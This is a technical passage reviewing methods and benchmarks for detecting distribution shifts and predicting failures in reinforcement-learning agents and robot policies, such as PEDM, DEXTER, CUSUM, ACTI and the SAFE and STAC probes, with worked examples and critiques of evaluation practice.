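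AUROC doesn't measure delay, because it ignores the order in which correct and missed detections occur. Suppose a change lasts for 100 steps. One detector misses the first 50 steps and flags the other 50, while another flags every second step. If both produce the same scores in a different order, they have the same AUROC, but the first detects the change after 50 steps and the second after at most one. Nasvytis and colleagues therefore also report the average detection time, counting an undetected change as taking the full length of the episode.

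### Where image methods should still work

Image methods can still work for changes that are visible in one frame. If a person in an unfamiliar costume enters the warehouse, or the camera turns upside down, the frame contains the information a good image detector needs. The detector still needs a threshold suited to repeated testing, but it doesn't have to model the robot's actions.

Müller and colleagues complain that early tests for agents consisted almost entirely of simple image changes, such as adding random noise to observations, replacing some with frames from another environment, or flipping them vertically. They argue that such tests reduce to ordinary pattern recognition, with the agent only supplying the images, and that pretrained vision models could probably detect many of the changes. This is a fair criticism of what the tests show about sequential decisions, although a real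 robot's camera can also fail in simple ways.

In *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2020) describe an early method that uses more information about the agent than an image detector would. It measures uncertainty in the agent's action-value function Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s. A network with ten outputs makes ten such estimates, and their variance is the measure of uncertainty. The variance should be small for states and actions that were common in training and larger elsewhere. The method flags anything whose uncertainty is more than one standard deviation above the training average.

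The tests used a grid world of 12 × 4 squares and LunarLander, a simulation of landing a spacecraft on a pad. After training, the start and goal positions in the grid world and the landing pad in LunarLander were moved. The ensemble-style networks performed well, with F1 scores of up to 0.903 in LunarLander, but a version that estimated uncertainty with dropout was unreliable.

The altered positions were visible in a single state, and the transition dynamics stayed the same. The method has no obvious way to detect the change from A, B, C to A, C, B, because the states and actions are all familiar and Q doesn't depend on which state actually comes next. This fits the results of Prashant and colleagues' LunarLander tests, where the method had an AUROC of 0.850 for unfamiliar states but only 0.583 for changes such as different gravity or wind.

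The threshold would also produce many false alarms over a long episode. If the uncertainties were Gaussian, about 16% of normal steps would lie more than one standard deviation above the average, or roughly 79 in 500 steps.

The grid-world test has a labelling problem much like the contamination in image benchmarks. In training, the agent starts in one of the five leftmost columns and the goal is in one of the five rightmost. The mildest change moves both ranges one column towards the centre, so each range keeps four of its five original columns. If the columns are equally likely and independent, 64% of the altered episodes have a start and a goal that could both have occurred in training. Sedlmeier and colleagues nevertheless count every step of these episodes as OOD. This may partly explain why the ensemble-style networks had their lowest grid-world F1 score, 0.674, on this change.

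Even when a change is visible, a detector that uses the agent's own features may lack the information to notice it. Designers often train agents in varied environments so that the agents learn to ignore colours, backgrounds and other details irrelevant to the task. Müller and colleagues describe a car trained only to travel along a motorway, which might ignore signs of a forest fire beside the road. Its features could then look the same with or without the smoke. A separate detector trained on the camera images could notice the smoke but might also flag a harmless new landscape. Müller and colleagues suggest using knowledge of the task to specify which changes the detector can safely ignore.

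## How well do detectors built for sequences work?

Detectors built for sequences use information that a single frame lacks, such as the agent's action, the state that followed it and the scores from earlier steps. They differ mainly in which of these they use.

### Comparing predictions with outcomes

One approach trains a model of the transition dynamics on normal episodes and scores each new step by the model's prediction error. RIQN (recurrent implicit quantile network), which Danesh and Fern introduced in 2021, uses the episode so far to draw several predictions of the next observation. Zollicoffer and colleagues describe the score as the average distance between these predictions and the actual observation, calculated separately for each number in the observation.

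PEDM (probabilistic ensemble dynamics model), from 2023, uses only the current state and action. Each network in an ensemble outputs a Gaussian distribution over the next state, and the detector draws several samples from each distribution. The version in OOD-RL-Bench scores a step by

z = min ‖s′ − ŝ‖²,

where s′ is the actual next state and the minimum runs over all the sampled predictions ŝ. Suppose the samples put a robot's next position at 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 metres. If the robot ends up at 1.05 metres, the score is 0.05² = 0.0025. If it ends up at 1.6 metres, the score is 0.5² = 0.25. Taking the minimum helps when a step has several normal outcomes, because only one sample has to come close to the outcome that occurs.

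A related detector, ensemble disagreement, measures how much the networks' predictions differ from each other but never compares them with the outcome. If the "forward" action suddenly moves an agent backwards from a familiar state, the networks' predictions still match, so this score stays low while PEDM's rises.

### Describing a window of steps

DEXTER, which Nasvytis and colleagues proposed, detects anomalies without modelling the dynamics. It treats each number in the observation as a separate time series and computes 794 statistics from the last 10 values, such as the median, the number of peaks and the correlation between successive values. An isolation forest then scores these statistics. The forest is a set of random decision trees that repeatedly split the training data into smaller groups. Unusual examples end up alone after fewer splits, so a short path through the trees gives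 a high anomaly score.

DEXTER scores each series separately and averages the scores, so it can't detect a change that affects only the relationship between two series. It also ignores actions.

Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, replaced the 794 statistics with two. One is the average of the window. The other measures how similar the latest value is to the earlier ones:

s · exp(−d/σ²), where d = Σ (x_last − xᵢ)².

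The constants s and σ control the scale and sensitivity. Training took about 2 seconds, compared with 4 minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER.

### Adding up small deviations

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which Page introduced in 1954, combines many weak signals into a stronger one. It keeps a running total

gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + eₜ − v − k),

where eₜ is the score at step t, v is the normal average score and k is a small allowance called the slack. The detector raises an alarm when g exceeds a threshold h. If v is 0 and k is 0.25, the scores 1.0, −0.5, 0.8 and 1.2 give totals of 0.75, 0, 0.55 and 1.5. In normal operation, the slack pulls the total back towards zero. If a change raises the average score by more than k, the total tends to climb.

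Suppose the scores are independent and Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and a change raises their mean from 0 to 0.5. The user allows about one false alarm per 9,750 steps, which keeps the chance of a false alarm in a 500-step episode at about 5%. A detector that judges each step separately then needs a threshold of 3.71. After the change, each score has a 0.066% chance of exceeding that threshold, so the first correct alarm takes about 1,500 steps on average, three times the length of the episode.

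For CUSUM, Siegmund's approximation gives the average number of steps before an alarm as

(exp(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²), with b = h + 1.166,

where Δ is the average amount that each step adds before any reset to zero. With a slack of 0.25, Δ is −0.25 before the change and 0.25 after it. A threshold of about 13 then gives roughly 9,750 steps between false alarms and only 49 steps to detect the change. CUSUM is therefore about 30 times faster at the same false-alarm rate.

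CUSUM is slower than the single-step detector for large changes. If the average score rises by 5, the single-step detector has a 90% chance of raising an alarm on the first step, while CUSUM gains 4.75 per step and needs about three steps. The calculation also assumes that normal scores have a constant average. If they drift upwards during an ordinary episode, CUSUM adds up the drift as it would a real change.

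RIQN applies CUSUM to the score of each number in the observation. DEXTER+C applies it to DEXTER's score, without any slack.

### Noise that changes only in its timing

In the time-correlated noise tests introduced in the previous section, from a random step onward, each noise value depends on the one before it (one-step correlation) or the one two steps earlier (two-step correlation). Nasvytis and colleagues trained the agents with uncorrelated noise of the same strength, so a detector has to detect the correlation, not just the presence of noise.

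They tested pure noise with no environment behind it, noise added to the agent's observations, and noise added to the state itself, which alters the dynamics. In Cartpole, the agent balances a pole on a cart, and Reacher is a simulated two-joint arm. "Medium" noise reduces the agent's reward by about 25%. The table gives AUROCs for one-step and two-step correlation, alongside the DEEDEE results from Aljaafari and colleagues, who repeated most of the tests.

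| Test | PEDM | DEXTER | DEEDEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure noise | 0.51, 0.50 | 0.89, 0.83 | – |
| Cartpole observations, medium noise | 0.60, 0.51 | 0.89, 0.90 | 0.96, 0.89 |
| Reacher observations, medium noise | 0.84, 0.51 | 0.91, 0.63 | 0.87, 0.80 |
| Cartpole state, medium noise | 0.63, 0.61 | 0.88, 0.80 | 0.87, 0.78 |
| Reacher state, medium noise | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.51, 0.70 | 0.87, 0.87 |

PEDM fails on pure noise because its prediction errors don't change when the noise becomes correlated. A model trained on independent noise can do no better than predict the average, and the correlated values are as far from the average as the independent ones. When Nasvytis and colleagues added CUSUM to PEDM, it still took 200 steps, the maximum, because CUSUM had no change in the errors to accumulate. DEXTER+C took 20 steps for one-step correlation and 28 for two-step.

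Aljaafari and colleagues leave open why DEEDEE detects correlated noise when neither of its features explicitly measures correlation over time. The reason is probably that correlation makes the window average vary more. The average of ten independent values with a standard deviation of 1 has a standard deviation of 0.32. If neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.95, the standard deviation of the average rises to 0.92, so windows with extreme averages become much more common. A version of DEEDEE that used only the average still scored 0.80 in both Cartpole tests with medium noise on the observations.

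PEDM does better than DEXTER when the physics changes sharply. On older Cartpole tests that alter actions, forces or masses, its AUROC for severe changes was between 0.90 and 1.00, against 0.55 to 0.71 for DEXTER. With CUSUM, PEDM raised an alarm within 3 steps on average, while DEXTER+C needed at least 50. For minor changes, DEXTER had the higher AUROC in four of the five Cartpole tests. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two, which is reasonable because PEDM responds to large errors at a single step and DEXTER responds to patterns over ten steps.

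Two details of the method make these numbers slightly less reliable. Nasvytis and colleagues report AUROC or 1 − AUROC, whichever is larger, so a detector that ranks changed steps as more normal can still get a high score. In practice, users must decide in advance whether high or low scores signal a change. The paper's pseudocode for DEXTER+C also resets the running total to zero during operation but not when setting the threshold. If the actual program did the same, the false-alarm rate could exceed the intended 1% of episodes.

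### A world model's surprise

Some agents learn a world model, a network that predicts how the environment will respond to their actions, and use it to practise. Zollicoffer and colleagues used one called DreamerV2 as a detector. It compresses each camera image x into a short code z and keeps a summary h of the episode so far. It predicts the code first from h alone, p(z | h), and then from h and the image together, p(z | h, x).

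The difference between these two distributions is called surprise. Zollicoffer and colleagues measure it with the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. To avoid choosing a threshold, they compare the surprise with two other divergences from the same model. They flag the image if

KL[p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h)] > KL[p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h₀)] − KL[p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h₀, x)],

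where h₀ is an empty history. The right-hand side measures how much the image helps a model that has no memory of the episode.

In a familiar situation, the surprise might be 0.5 and the two divergences on the right might be 10 and 3. The limit is then 10 − 3 = 7, so the detector accepts the image. After a change, the surprise might rise to 6. The image might also become less useful on its own, raising the second divergence to 8 and lowering the limit to 2, so the detector flags the image. If the image makes the memoryless prediction worse, the limit is negative and the detector always flags it.

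Having no threshold is useful when nobody knows what changes to expect, but it means the user can't tune the rule to give fewer false alarms. The rule also works only once the model has trained well, because early in training it flags everything.

The tests used video games, a small grid world and simulated robots, all with images as input. The false-positive rate was at most 1% in every environment, against averages of 31% for RIQN on Atari games and 28% on the simulated robots. Delays count from the first step at which the change was observable, so they leave out any time before the agent encountered it. These are some of the results:

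| Environment and change | World model: delay, AUROC | RIQN: delay, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway, invisible cars | under 0.01 steps, at least 0.99 | 2.9 steps, 0.94 |
| Kangaroo, swapped floors | 9.9 steps, 0.79 | 166.3 steps, 0.54 |
| Seaquest, altered gravity | 45.8 steps, 0.95 | 157.3 steps, 0.39 |
| Cartpole, low damping | 20.2 steps, 0.78 | 5.3 steps, 0.54 |
| Four-legged robot, high damping | 112.9 steps, 0.51 | 103.0 steps, 0.49 |

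The world model detects many visible changes immediately but takes longer to detect some changes in physics, and it does no better than guessing when the four-legged robot's damping changes. RIQN's short delay on Cartpole is not a real advantage, because its false-positive rate there was as high as 68%, and a detector that flags most normal steps will soon flag an abnormal one too.

A grid-world experiment shows how the agent's training can cause misleading alarms. The agent had learned to walk through a door from left to right, so the world model had little experience of the door from the other side. When the goal stopped working in a test, the detector often flagged the unfamiliar view of the door instead of the broken goal, and its accuracy was 49%. Training the agent from both sides of the door raised accuracy to 91%, but that requires knowing which unfamiliar views will matter.

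### Nine faults in a lunar lander

OOD-RL-Bench compares eight detectors on one trained policy for LunarLander, the spacecraft simulation from the previous section. Eight numbers describe the lander's position, speed, tilt, rotation and leg contacts. Mittag and colleagues fitted the detectors to 30 normal episodes and tested them on nine anomalies, with 20 episodes for each. Episodes last up to 500 steps, and every anomaly runs from step 166 to the end.

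The drift in normal scores mentioned earlier can inflate the results of these tests. If a detector's score were just the step number divided by 100, every score after step 166 would be higher than every earlier one. A test that compares later steps with earlier ones would give this useless detector an AUROC of 1, even if the anomaly had no effect.

Mittag and colleagues avoid this with a matched-time comparison. They run each episode twice from the same random seed, once with the anomaly and once without, and compare scores only from the steps after the onset. In the example, the two runs have identical scores at those steps, so the AUROC is 0.5.

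The correction lowered the average AUROC from 0.901 to 0.539 for a detector that measures Lyapunov divergence, which is how quickly similar stretches of a trajectory move apart. Even in episodes with no anomaly, this detector separated late steps from early ones with an AUROC of 0.812. PEDM's average fell less, from 0.935 to 0.874.

These are the matched-time averages over the nine anomalies:

| Detector | AUROC | FPR@95 | Steps to first alarm |
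|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.874 | 37.8% | 271.9 |
| Time-series features | 0.839 | 38.4% | 49.2 |
| Kernel density | 0.730 | 60.9% | 163.1 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 64.2% | 131.6 |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 66.8% | 130.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 74.3% | 108.9 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.539 | 74.2% | 261.6 |
| CUSUM | 0.495 | 80.6% | 145.5 |

Anomalies are the positive class here, so FPR@95 is the share of clean steps a detector flags when it catches 95% of anomalous ones. Even PEDM flags more than a third of clean steps at that detection rate.

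The worked example assumed a constant normal average, so it doesn't conflict with CUSUM's score here. In LunarLander, CUSUM separated late steps from early ones in normal episodes with an AUROC of 0.637, so it was probably accumulating ordinary drift. Its performance also depends on the score it adds up, and accumulating a poor score for longer doesn't improve it.

### Which faults are hard to detect?

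The averages conceal large differences between the anomalies. The table gives the detector with the highest AUROC for each one, and 334 steps is the longest possible delay:

| Anomaly | Effect | Best detector | AUROC | Steps to first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Random errors in all readings | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Sensor dropout | Random readings become zero | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0.9 |
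| Correlation break | Some readings swap places in time | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.0 |
| Regime switch | Readings shift and vary more | Kernel density | 0.997 | 0.0 |
| Stuck actuator | The lander repeats an old action | Kernel density | 0.919 | 45.3 |
| Dynamics scaling | Every movement grows | PEDM | 0.927 | 297.3 |
| Gradual drift | Movements grow over 200 steps | PEDM | 0.869 | 326.1 |
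| Observation delay | Readings arrive several steps late | PEDM | 0.697 | 322.8 |
| Action-conditioned dynamics | Movements grow only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 | 334.0 |

Sensor faults are easy to detect because they make the readings jump or take strange values. Delayed observations are much harder to detect because the readings still follow one another normally, and only their mismatch with the recorded actions reveals the fault.

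The 0.636 for action-conditioned dynamics may be low partly because the test counts every step after the onset as anomalous, including those where the main engine is off and the movement is normal. If the engine fired on 30% of these steps, a detector that detected every altered movement and guessed on the rest would score only 0.65.

PEDM ranks steps best on average, but it takes 272 steps to raise an alarm. Mittag and colleagues set its threshold at the highest score from held-out normal data, while most other detectors use a high percentile. Many of PEDM's scores rise after a fault but stay below this maximum. It never raised an alarm for the action-conditioned dynamics fault. CUSUM was the fastest detector for that fault, at 146 steps, but its AUROC was 0.470, so its alarms were probably unrelated to the fault.

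Time-series features are the more practical choice for dynamics scaling. Their AUROC of 0.899 is slightly below PEDM's 0.927, but they raise an alarm after 27 steps, compared with 297 for PEDM.

A detector's score also depends on how severe the fault is. When dynamics scaling makes each movement 2.2 times as large (a severity of 0.8), PEDM has an AUROC of 0.927. When movements are 15% larger (a severity of 0.1), its AUROC drops to 0.608. Any average over such tests therefore depends on the severities the researchers chose.

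### Running the model backwards

Mittag and colleagues later used the same framework for a larger study, with six environments, ten separately trained policies in each and fifteen detectors. Some transitions are hard to predict even in normal operation, so a large prediction error doesn't always mean a fault. The researchers wanted to test an idea from physics, that comparing the two directions of time might cancel this difficulty if it is present in both.

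Their detector, ACTI, learns a forward model of the next state and a reverse model of the previous one. It computes

i = log q_f(s′ | s, a) − log q_r(s | s′, a),

where q_f and q_r are the probability densities from the two models. It measures how far i is from its normal average at that step of the episode, in standard deviations, and averages the result over the last 20 steps. This corrects for normal drift and smooths out random variation.

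ACTI had the highest average AUROC, 0.958, compared with 0.917 for PEDM. But a version of ACTI with only the forward model raised alarms about 2 steps sooner, and its AUROC differed from the full version's by only 0.002, which was not statistically significant. The experiments therefore gave no support to the idea that motivated the detector, and Mittag and colleagues recommend the simpler version.

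The other parts of ACTI's design explain more. At medium severity, averaging over 20 steps instead of using one raised the AUROC by 0.040. Correcting for drift at each step added 0.009 and shortened the detection delay by 16 steps. PEDM had neither and might match ACTI with the same processing, so ACTI's lead of 0.041 is weak evidence that its underlying model is better.

Including the agent's action added only 0.010. The policies nearly always chose the same action in a given state, so the action carried little extra information. An early trial with a single policy and no matched-time comparison had suggested a gain of 0.09.

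ACTI and PEDM raised alarms after 11.1 and 12.5 steps on average, much sooner than PEDM did in OOD-RL-Bench. But both used thresholds that flagged about 5% of clean steps. A detector flagging 5% of steps at random would raise its first alarm after about 20 steps, so these delays are less impressive than they look. The same thresholds would also produce the 25 false alarms per 500-step episode calculated earlier.

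The main comparison also used only sensor noise, dropout, regime switches and stuck actuators, all of which were fairly easy to detect in OOD-RL-Bench. Mittag and colleagues chose anomalies whose severity they could control in every environment, without looking at the detectors' results. They could not do this for observation delay and action-conditioned dynamics in four of the six environments. In two environments where they could test observation delay, ACTI scored about 0.68, no better than PEDM's result in the earlier benchmark.

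### Small simulated worlds

In most of these tests, the world is described by a few numbers. LunarLander has eight, and the largest robot in the ACTI study, a simulated humanoid, has 45. The Breakout game in that study has a 10 × 10 grid. Some detectors take longer to run on larger inputs. DEXTER took a median of 18 milliseconds per step across the six environments and 117 in Breakout, which is too slow for a robot that chooses an action 50 times a second. ACTI took less than 0.002 milliseconds.

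Simulators also make normal behaviour unusually predictable. A real warehouse floor has dust, uneven loads and people walking past, so a dynamics model would make larger errors there even when nothing was wrong, which would make small faults harder to detect. Nasvytis and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only in simulation, and list testing the transfer from simulation to reality as future work.

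Five of the nine anomalies in OOD-RL-Bench, including sensor noise, are added to the recording of a normal episode after it has finished, so the policy chose its actions using clean readings. A real lander with a noisy sensor would react to the noise and might soon fly differently. The near-perfect scores therefore reflect how well detectors spot corrupted recordings more than how well they spot failing machines.

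The policy does react to the four faults applied during the episode, but the two matched runs then diverge. By step 300, one lander may have landed while the other is still in the air, and a detector may respond to that difference instead of the fault. This probably explains why kernel density, which ignores actions, was best at detecting the stuck actuator.

Rankings also change from one small environment to another. In the ACTI study, time-series features scored 0.913 on LunarLander but only 0.698 on Acrobot, a swinging two-link pendulum. The detector that ranks first on one LunarLander policy, with 20 episodes per anomaly, may not rank first elsewhere.

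In all of these tests, the researchers chose when the change began, and it lasted until the end of the episode. That suits CUSUM and smoothing, which need time to accumulate evidence. They would get much less evidence from a loose cable that fails for three steps, recovers, and fails again a minute later.

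## Does an unfamiliar input mean that a robot will fail?

The detectors in the previous section respond to changes in an agent's sensors or surroundings, but someone watching a robot arm put a bowl on a plate usually cares more about whether the bowl gets there. A novelty detector may raise an alarm at a new tablecloth even though the robot grasps the bowl as well as ever. It also can't warn that the bowl will slip if the table looks exactly as it did in training, because nothing looks unusual until the bowl is already falling.

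Both mismatches are common in tests of vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. In *VLA-Scope*, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) ran one such model, OpenVLA, 1,400 times in simulation after changing the background, camera, instruction, lighting, image noise, object layout or robot's starting position. The model succeeded 751 times, so an alarm that predicted failure after every change would have been wrong more than half the time. The failure rate ranged from 27.5% for new layouts to 77.5% for camera changes.

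A robot can also fail when its input is familiar. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) reports that OpenVLA failed in 43 of 100 episodes on a harder set of tasks. The images in these episodes were unaltered, so a perfect novelty detector would have missed all 43 failures.

The distinction between unfamiliar inputs and failures also applies to failure detection for image classifiers. But a robot's failure develops over many steps, and an alarm is most useful while there is still time to stop the robot.

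### Alarms based on performance

*Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021) defines OOD by the robot's performance. Each attempt has a cost between 0 and 1, for example 0 if the robot lifts the object and 1 if it doesn't. New environments are OOD if the policy's expected cost in them is higher than in the environments it was trained for. A strange-looking tablecloth therefore doesn't make an environment OOD if it doesn't affect grasping.

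Nobody knows the true expected cost in the training distribution, so Farid and colleagues train the policy in a way that yields an upper bound on it. With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

expected cost ≤ average cost in training + √R, where R = (D₂ + ln(2√m / (δ/2)³)) / 2m.

m is the number of training environments, and D₂ measures how far training moved the distribution of policy weights from a distribution chosen beforehand. Even if D₂ is zero and δ is 1%, √R is about 0.10 for 1,000 environments and 0.03 for 10,000, so a small decline in performance can stay within the bound.

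After deployment, the detector tests whether the robot has failed too often to be consistent with the bound. Suppose the bound allows a failure rate of 10%, and the robot fails to lift four of the first ten objects. If the true failure rate were 10% or less, four or more failures in ten attempts would occur at most 1.3% of the time, so a test at the 5% level would raise an alarm.

The detector can also classify the environments as not OOD or return no verdict. The guarantee limits the probability of each wrong verdict, but it doesn't ensure that the detector will reach one. It assumes that the new environments are independent draws from one source and applies to the average over that source, not to the attempt in progress.

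The robot also learns each cost only when the attempt ends. In the example, the alarm comes after four failed grasps, which is acceptable for wooden blocks but not for wine glasses. A graded cost, such as how close a drone comes to an obstacle, could reveal a problem before anything breaks. Farid and colleagues report that their method detected harmful changes within a handful of trials, in simulation and on real hardware.

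### Signs of failure during an attempt

To stop a robot before it drops the bowl, a monitor must use evidence from the current attempt. This evidence can come from a probe, a small model that computes a score from a larger network's internal features. *SAFE* (2025), unrelated to the object-detection filter of the same name, trains a probe on successful and failed attempts at several tasks. At each step, the probe turns the VLA model's final-layer features into a number between 0 and 1, and the running total is the failure score. Training raises the total for failed attempts and lowers it for successful ones.

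The motivation was a plot of one model's features, in which failed attempts at different tasks ended up in the same region. In one attempt, the features entered that region when the robot dropped a pot.

Labelling a whole attempt as a failure can mislead the probe. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, give the example of a robot that grasps a carrot correctly and fails only when placing it in a bowl. If every step counts as failure, the probe learns that a good grasp is a bad sign. Their training method instead compares the highest score in a failed attempt with the highest score in a successful one, using the loss

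max(0, m − max sₜ(failed) + max sₜ(successful)),

where sₜ is the score at step t and m is a margin. The loss is zero once the failed attempt's peak is higher by at least m, wherever that peak occurs. A second loss finds the sharpest rise in a failed attempt's score and pushes the average score after it above the average before it.

Another sign of failure is a series of inconsistent plans. Many policies plan a sequence of actions, execute the first few and then plan again. If a policy plans 16 steps and executes 8, the second half of each plan covers the same period as the first half of the next. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes STAC, which samples many plans each time, measures the distance between the two distributions of overlapping actions and adds up these distances over the attempt. STAC compares distributions because two single plans could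 differ although nothing is wrong, for example if a policy consistently gives equal odds to passing a cup on the left or the right.

STAC can't detect the failure when a robot steadily puts the bowl in the wrong place. The full system, Sentinel, first published by Agia and colleagues in 2024, therefore also uses a vision-language model to check from the video so far whether the robot is making progress. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer, so this part suits failures that develop slowly.

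### Conformal thresholds

Most of these monitors set their thresholds by conformal calibration. This method uses scores from successful attempts to choose a threshold that a new successful attempt will exceed with probability at most α.

Suppose the threshold is the highest score reached in any of 19 successful attempts. If another successful attempt comes from the same source, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the highest score, so the new attempt has a 1 in 20 chance of causing a false alarm. As with the whole-episode thresholds described earlier, this 5% applies to the entire attempt, not to each step.

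A constant threshold works poorly for a running total, which grows even during successful attempts. Functional conformal prediction uses a threshold that changes over time, μₜ + bₜ, where μₜ is the average score of successful attempts at step t and bₜ is a margin. In a simple version, the margin is constant and depends on how far each calibration attempt rose above the average. If the average is 2 at step 10 and 8 at step 50, a margin of 3 gives thresholds of 5 and 11. A score of 6 then triggers an alarm at step 10 but not at step 50.

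The guarantee limits false alarms in successful attempts, but it does not limit how many failures the monitor misses. It also requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration attempts and the new one is equally probable. A distribution shift breaks this assumption. If the calibration attempts took place at tidy tables and the robot now works at cluttered ones, even its successful attempts may have higher scores, and the false alarm rate can exceed α. If the scores are lower, the monitor may miss more failures. The same problem arises in *SAFE*, where the thresholds come from tasks used in training but the main tests involve new tasks.

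### Novelty scores against failure predictors

A novelty score can be a poor predictor of failure. In one of Agia's experiments, two simulated robots had to close boxes whose sizes differed from those in training, and they succeeded 41% of the time. Three scores that compared image features with those from earlier successful attempts flagged every failure, but also every success. The best version of STAC flagged 99% of the failures and only 7% of the successes. Feature similarity worked well in another task, pushing an object across a table, because unfamiliar states tended to coincide with failure.

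When robots failed without moving erratically, STAC alone caught 44% of the failures. Sentinel, which combines STAC with a vision-language model, caught 93%, with a false-alarm rate 7 percentage points higher. In 20 attempts to push a real chair, Sentinel detected all ten failures and raised one false alarm.

Each policy in these experiments had learned a single task. When *SAFE* tested STAC on VLA models with new tasks, STAC's AUROC ranged from 47.9% for the model π0 to 85.3% for a variant, π0-FAST. Inconsistent plans are evidently a much better sign of failure for some policies than for others.

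Park and colleagues compared probes with novelty scores on three VLA models. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent, the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes accepted, so guessing scores 50. The first number in each cell is for tasks used to train the detectors, and the second is for new tasks. LogpZO is a novelty score from a learned model of normal features.

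| Test | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours | LogpZO | SAFE probe | Hide-and-Seek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated | 67.0, 51.3 | 75.8, 63.9 | 65.8, 54.5 | 82.3, 77.5 | 85.2, 83.4 |
| π0, simulated | 78.8, 63.4 | 58.0, 62.3 | 78.6, 68.1 | 87.0, 80.1 | 88.5, 89.2 |
| π0.5, simulated | 63.7, 61.1 | 53.5, 70.4 | 61.8, 67.4 | 78.8, 64.1 | 85.6, 71.3 |
| π0.5, real robot, cubes | 68.3, 68.1 | 67.4, 65.8 | 69.9, 66.0 | 99.2, 79.7 | 96.6, 91.4 |
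| π0.5, real robot, kitchen | 77.9, 63.0 | 69.3, 64.4 | 89.5, 83.7 | 78.4, 87.8 | 96.8, 97.2 |

Hide-and-Seek does best on new tasks throughout, but the SAFE probe doesn't always beat the novelty scores. In the π0.5 simulation, the nearest-neighbour score outperforms the probe on new tasks and nearly matches Hide-and-Seek. Park and colleagues used examples of failures to compute the novelty scores, which made the comparison fairer. A detector with only familiar examples would probably do worse.

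The gap is smaller in *SAFE*. Averaged over four combinations of model and simulator, its probe had an AUROC of 81.4% on familiar tasks, compared with 81.3% for nearest neighbours. On new tasks, the probe scored 78.0% and nearest neighbours 73.9%. With π0 on one set of new tasks, Mahalanobis distance slightly outperformed the probe, at 74.3% compared with 73.3%. An earlier comparison, *FAIL-Detect*, found that learned novelty scores worked best for robots that perform a single task. This is plausible because a departure from routine is more likely to indicate failure when a robot has only one task.

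### Unfamiliar kinds of disturbance

An input can be unfamiliar because of a new kind of disturbance, even when the task is familiar. Mahato and Ren trained a probe on OpenVLA's activations while a black rectangle covered part of the image, which cut the success rate from 57% to 17%. In failed episodes, the probe had to rank the last 15 steps before a logged failure above earlier steps. It did so with an AUROC of 97.2% on the covered images, but only 68.9% when the image was shifted instead, a disturbance absent from its training. They also tried predicting failure from how much the model's actions disagreed across slightly altered images. On the covered images, this method's AUROC was 49.6%, near the 50% expected by chance. The study did not include an OOD score.

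Even the 97.2% is probably too optimistic, because training and testing used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed. The probe also issued an average of 3.32 separate warnings per episode on unaltered images, with the threshold set at the 95th percentile of scores on those images. Some of these warnings may have been correct, since OpenVLA often fails without any disturbance. A third condition, altered colours, reportedly caused no failures in 100 episodes. This is hard to reconcile with the 43 failures on unaltered images, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of colour.

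Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, try to prepare the probe for such changes. They add distractor objects and reword instructions, run the robot again, and use these attempts in both training and calibration. The tests then include other changes, such as different lighting and starting positions. The table shows F1 scores averaged over values of α from 10% to 90%:

| Policy | SAFE probe | SAFECAST | Always predicting failure |
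|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 0.713 | 0.753 | 0.527 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.859 | 0.873 | 0.831 |
| π0, real robot | 0.409 | 0.541 | 0.732 |
| π0-FAST, real robot | 0.748 | 0.805 | 0.765 |

SAFECAST improves on the SAFE probe in every row of the results table. But about 58% of the real π0 attempts failed, so always predicting failure has a precision of 0.58 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 score of 0.73. SAFECAST scored below 0.73 at every reported α. Always predicting failure gets a high F1 score when failures are this common, but SAFECAST's result is still poor. Adding more kinds of altered attempts to the training and calibration data generally made detection worse. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not restore exchangeability, and they include no OOD scores in the comparison.

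Zhu and colleagues detect novelty first and then predict failure. Before the robot moves, a classifier uses the image and instruction to detect whether the input is unfamiliar and, if so, which of the seven changes has occurred. If the input is unfamiliar, a second model predicts whether the robot will fail, using the type of change, the actions so far and an average of OpenVLA's internal features.

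The novelty stage had an AUROC of 94.5%. For predicting failure, the AUROC rose from 68.5% after 10 actions to 85.0% after 60, compared with 80.6% for a SAFE probe trained on the same data. Predicting failure from the type of change alone gave an AUROC of only 67.4%, so knowing what is new about a scene is modest evidence of whether the robot will fail. Stopping the robot as soon as the score exceeded 0.5 would have caught 84% of failures by step 60, but also interrupted 51% of successful attempts. Zhu and colleagues tested on tasks left out of training, but all seven kinds of change were in the training data, so their results don't show how the system would handle a new kind of change.

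### Why keep a novelty alarm?

The SAFE probe needs examples of failure, which are expensive to collect when a failed attempt can damage the robot or its surroundings. STAC needs only successful attempts, but someone still has to run the robot to get them. A novelty detector can use familiar inputs alone. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, a nearest-neighbour score of this kind detected the altered scenes with an AUROC of 81.8%. The trained classifier reached 94.5%, but the nearest-neighbour score was not fitted to any of the seven changes.

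A probe may also miss kinds of failure that were absent from its training data. If every failure in that data involved a dropped object, the probe may not detect a gripper crushing what it holds. The labels also leave out some kinds of harm. A robot that puts the bowl on the plate but knocks over a glass may count as successful, because the test checks only the bowl.

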